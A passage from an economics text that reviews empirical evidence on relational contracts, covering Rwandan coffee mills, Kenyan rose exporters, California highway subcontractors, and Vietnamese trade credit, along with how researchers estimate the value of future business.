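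They then compared mills whose surroundings were equally suitable within 5 km but differed in suitability in the ring between 5 and 10 km away. Mills with a more suitable ring had more rivals because of the ring's water and terrain. This comparison isolates the effect of competition if the ring affects the mill only through competition. Roads and coffee trees might violate this condition by helping farmers directly, but the results held when the researchers left both out. The ring's suitability was also unrelated to farmers' access to other markets, jobs and financial services.

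Each additional rival within 10 km lowered the index by 0.28 standard deviations. A simple comparison of mills gave a fall of only 0.12, perhaps because rivals tend to open in places where relationships work well. All three practices declined by similar amounts. The mills processed fewer cherries at a higher average cost, and the quality of their coffee fell.

An additional mill also reduced farmers' revenue by about 8%, because they sold fewer cherries to mills, processed more coffee at home, and did not get higher prices. Home-processed coffee earned them the equivalent of about 140 Rwandan francs per kilogram of cherries, while mills paid about 200. But it can be stored, so farmers can sell it months later when they need cash.

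Macchiavello and Morjaria's model shows why a higher price at harvest may not make up for a lost second payment. Suppose a farmer needs equal amounts of money at harvest and later in the year, and a mill pays him 100 francs at each date. If he can't trust the mill to pay later, he has to process 59% of his crop at home, which leaves him with about 82 francs at each date. The mill's harvest price would have to rise from 200 francs to 350 to make him as well off as he was with the two payments. The example exaggerates the loss, because real second payments were only 5% to 10% of the total.

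Competing mills weakened relational contracts in two ways. A mill had weaker relational contracts with farmers who lived closer to a competitor and could more easily sell there. Its relational contracts were also weaker when it faced more competition from mills its farmers could not reach, because those mills took business from it and made it less likely to survive and pay what it owed.

The harm from competition probably depends on both sides being able to cheat. When only the buyer can cheat, sellers may compete by offering more credit. As Macchiavello and Morjaria note, Tarek Ghani and Tristan Reed found evidence of this in Sierra Leone after a new ice manufacturer entered the market.

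Macchiavello and Morjaria also caution that the average mill already had six rivals, so they estimate the effect of adding roughly a seventh rival, not of breaking up a monopoly. The damage appears to be smaller for mills with fewer than four rivals and to grow as the number of rivals rises.

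## How much is future business worth in observed relationships?

In the running example, keeping the agreement is assumed to add 6 per period to the pair's surplus. Nobody can look up the equivalent figure for two real firms, because their promises are often unwritten and the gains they expect from each other lie in the future.

The length of a relationship is a poor measure of how much its future business is worth. Partners who have traded for ten years may be protecting their future trade, but they may also suit each other unusually well, know each other's methods, or never have looked for anyone else. The Rwandan coffee study measured how far mills and farmers relied on promises, but not how much they valued their future trade.

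Researchers have found several ways to estimate the value of future business. They can work out the largest gain from cheating that a party passed up, since its future business must have been worth at least that much. They can watch which promises a firm keeps when a shock prevents it from keeping them all. Or they can compare similar dealings when more or less work is on the way.

### The largest temptation resisted

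When a principal pays a promised bonus of 8, a researcher can infer that the principal's future gains from the relationship are worth at least 8 today. They may be worth much more. In the running example, where δ is 0.9, a future gain of 6 per period is worth 54 today.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The Value of Relationships*, applied this idea to Kenyan exporters who sell roses directly to foreign buyers, mostly wholesalers. They used customs records of every shipment from August 2004 to August 2008 and focused on 189 established relationships. Courts are little help in this trade because a buyer can refuse to pay by claiming that the roses arrived in poor condition, and the exporter can always claim otherwise. Exporters can also sell through the Dutch flower auctions, so the auction price shows how much they could gain by breaking a promise to a direct buyer.

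Suppose an exporter has promised a buyer 200,000 roses at 11 cents each for the week of Valentine's Day, when the auction pays 16 cents. The buyer could save €22,000 by taking the roses and not paying. The exporter could gain €10,000 by sending them to the auction. If both keep their word, their future dealings must be worth at least €22,000 to the buyer and €10,000 to the exporter, or €32,000 together. This total is the number of roses times the auction price, because the contract price cancels out.

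For each relationship, Macchiavello and Morjaria found the week of the season in which this total was highest. In the season before the violence of 2008, the peak averaged 384% of a relationship's weekly revenue, or nearly four weeks of sales. The calculation assumes that a party can cheat on only one week's roses before the relationship ends. If the relationship took longer to end, the minimum would be higher.

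The minimum equals the true value if the partners already trade as much as their trust allows. In that case, an unexpected 10% rise in the auction price would make cheating 10% more tempting, and the partners would have to trade about 10% less to keep their promises credible. Macchiavello and Morjaria estimate that trade fell by 9.4%. They also find no clear change in contract prices. This fits the theory, because a higher contract price would tempt the exporter less but the buyer more.

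This evidence is weaker than the close match suggests. The margin of error for the fall runs from about 2% to about 17%. An exporter who simply sold more at auction whenever the auction paid more would also ship less to direct buyers.

The estimated value of a given relationship also grew over time, rising by about 53% when the number of past shipments doubled. Levin's constant contract predicts no such rise. Macchiavello and Morjaria attribute it to learning, since each delivery makes the buyer more confident that the exporter is reliable, and the partners then expect more from each other. The rise alone does not prove this, because partners might also become more productive as they get used to working together.

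### What exporters protected in a crisis

Ethnic violence in Kenya helped to separate these explanations. It broke out in parts of the country after a disputed presidential election in December 2007, a few weeks before Valentine's Day. None of the 74 exporters whom Macchiavello and Morjaria interviewed had expected it. Those in the affected regions lost half their workers on average and had to choose which buyers to supply.

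If buyers are learning about exporters, an exporter's effort for a buyer should rise and then fall as the relationship ages. A new relationship is not yet worth much, so the exporter has little to protect. Later it is worth more, and a missed delivery could still damage the buyer's trust. Once the buyer is almost certain the exporter is reliable, a missed delivery hardly changes his opinion, just as one failure did little harm to an agent with a reputation of 0.99.

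Macchiavello and Morjaria measured reliability as shipments in the week of the violence divided by the same relationship's normal weekly shipments. In the affected regions, reliability rose and then fell as relationships aged, while elsewhere it did not vary with age. Their estimates imply that sellers delivered about 50 percentage points more of the normal volume in relationships with 500 past shipments than in new ones, and that this difference disappeared by 1,000 shipments. The exact pattern is uncertain because only 94 of the relationships were in the affected regions, and about a quarter of those were past the peak.

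Kenyan flower exporters gave up money to protect their direct buyers during the electoral violence. Auction prices were higher than most contract prices, yet exporters in the affected regions cut their auction sales by about half and their direct sales by only 16%. *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry*, by Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, also found that firms with direct buyers lost less production and fewer workers. Exporters had reason to worry about losing these buyers. In the affected regions, 17% of relationships did not survive to the next season, compared with 8.5% elsewhere, and less reliable relationships were more likely to end.

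The main rival explanation is insurance, since buyers and exporters may have had an understanding that each would help the other through bad times. If so, buyers should have paid more during the crisis, but contract prices did not rise. Macchiavello and Morjaria add that insurance would have given exporters more leeway to fall short on deliveries in more valuable relationships, whereas exporters in older and more valuable relationships tended to be more reliable. The oldest relationships are an exception, and their lower reliability could reflect this leeway.

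### When little more work is coming

The Kenyan study infers the value of future business from people's current behavior. Another approach is to find something that changes how much future work two partners have without changing how well they suit each other.

Gil and Marion (2009), in *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting*, found such a case in California highway construction. The state awards each contract to the lowest acceptable bidder, and bidders must name their main subcontractors. No contract can cover every problem on a building site. Once work begins, a subcontractor can demand extra money or do less than it promised, because replacing it would be expensive. The prospect of more work from the same contractor discourages this, so the contractor can expect lower costs and make a lower bid.

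Gil and Marion studied 5,120 contracts from May 1996 to October 2005, with about 26,000 bids from 1,735 firms. For each bid, they counted how often the firm had used the named subcontractors on earlier contracts it had won. They then compared bids by the same firm, adjusting for the state's own cost estimate, the number of rivals and the firm's other work.

On average, firms that had worked more with their subcontractors submitted lower bids. Past dealings may have taught the partners to coordinate, or they may be a sign that the partners expect to work together again. To separate these explanations, Gil and Marion counted the contracts that the state put up for bid in the same district over the following year. The 12 districts averaged about 45 contracts each per year. The table uses their estimates to compare a firm that has used its subcontractors seven times with one that has never used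 them.

| State contracts in the district over the next year | Reduction in the bid from seven past dealings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% (not statistically different from zero) |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 45 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Partners keep what they have learned about each other even when the state plans fewer roads, so if learning were the whole explanation, a firm would bid just as low on the last job before a quiet year. The threat of losing future work, by contrast, has no force when there is none to lose. *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

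They counted all the state's contracts in the district instead of the jobs that the two partners later did together. This matters because partners who work well together bid low now and also get more joint work later, so a link between the two would prove little. The state's need for roads does not depend on how well a paving firm and a fencing firm get along. Contracts between one and two years away had no such effect, perhaps because firms did not yet know about them or gave them little weight. This also makes it less likely that the result reflects some lasting difference between busy and quiet districts.

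The effect is small, though, and the data leave out contracts from local governments, which spent almost as much on highway construction as the state did, so a district with no state contracts may still have had plenty of work. Past dealings also seem to matter for reasons unrelated to future business. Gil and Marion found that the 20 largest firms favored familiar subcontractors even when little work was coming. Learning or habit may therefore explain much of how firms choose subcontractors, while the prospect of future work explains more of what they bid.

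### Who gets trusted

Other studies compare firms that have different reasons to be trusted. This is easier than finding a shock, but harder to interpret.

Nobody knows exactly how much work a custom software project will take. A client can insist on a fixed price, which leaves the developer to absorb any overrun, or pay for the time spent and trust the developer not to waste it. If reputation matters, an established developer should get different terms from a newcomer. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, examined 230 projects by 125 Indian software firms. Both the original contracts and the outcomes of renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflect reputation. Macchiavello and Morjaria note that the type of contract was strongly related to the firm's age. But older firms may also be more skilled, or attract clients with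 different kinds of projects.

In a doctoral thesis, Jardine (2025) avoids part of this problem by studying a single company, France's largest operator of parking lots. The thesis analyzes the wording of the company's contracts with French towns. The contracts were more rigid in some respects when the company's manager was new. This suggests that some of the trust was in the previous manager rather than the company, although new managers may also have their own ways of writing contracts.

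Trade credit measures trust more directly, because a manufacturer who delivers goods before being paid gives the customer a chance to cheat. McMillan and Woodruff (1999), in *Interfirm Relationships and Informal Credit in Vietnam*, surveyed 259 private manufacturers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City between 1995 and 1997. Of the managers, 91% said that no court could enforce a contract with a customer. In the 224 relationships with private customers for which the data were complete, customers paid an average of 38% of the bill after delivery.

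| Comparison | Difference in the share of the bill paid after delivery |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's main competitor is within 1 km | 13 percentage points less |
| Relationship is two years old instead of new | 14 points more |
| Manufacturer first heard of the customer through other firms | 20 points more |
| Manufacturer talks to the customer's other suppliers at least monthly | 19 points more |

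The first row fits the theory of outside options, since a nearby competitor gives the customer somewhere else to buy. Similarly, the manufacturers' own suppliers gave 11 points less credit to manufacturers that could replace them within a day.

The last two rows could mean that other firms provide information about a customer, or that they would also punish him if he did not pay. McMillan and Woodruff reasoned that information matters most at the start, before the manufacturer has any experience of the customer, whereas the threat of punishment continues to matter. The benefit of visiting the customer before the first sale shrank from 10 points after one year to 1 point after three. The benefit of an introduction through other firms did not shrink, which suggests that the threat of punishment plays a role. But neither trend was statistically clear.

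Among manufacturers with 50 or fewer workers, but not larger ones, those in regular contact with a customer's other suppliers tended to give that customer more credit. A small firm may need those suppliers' help because losing its goods alone would not hurt the customer much.

The main difficulty is that the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Manufacturers who trusted a customer from the start may have given him more credit and kept him longer. Manufacturers who had already given a customer a lot of credit had more reason to ask other suppliers about him. Macchiavello and Morjaria criticize both the Indian and the Vietnamese studies for relying on comparisons at a single point in time, which cannot account for unobserved differences between firms or their clients.

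### Which predictions remain untested?

These studies mostly test whether trust depends on future business, and the best of them support the theory that it does. They provide less evidence on the form the agreement should take. The growth in the value of the Kenyan relationships fits neither Levin's constant contract nor Fuchs's contract with periodic reviews. None of the studies observes discretionary bonuses, so they cannot test whether the best contract pays only two amounts, or whether such bonuses shrink when total pay is high.

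None of them measures patience separately from the gains from trade either. A future worth 9 today could come from a gain of 6 per period with δ at 0.6, or a gain of 1 per period with δ at 0.9. The two pairs can make equally large promises now. But if a new outside option reduced the gain by 0.5 per period, the future would still be worth 8.25 to the impatient pair and only 4.5 to the patient one. Only the impatient pair could then sustain the bonus of 8 in the running example.

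Most of this evidence also concerns trade between firms. Data on chief executives and fund managers show how their explicit pay changes over a career, but not how much a continued relationship is worth to an ordinary employee or their employer. Employment has no equivalent of the Dutch flower auctions, so researchers can't look up each week what a worker's effort would have earned elsewhere.
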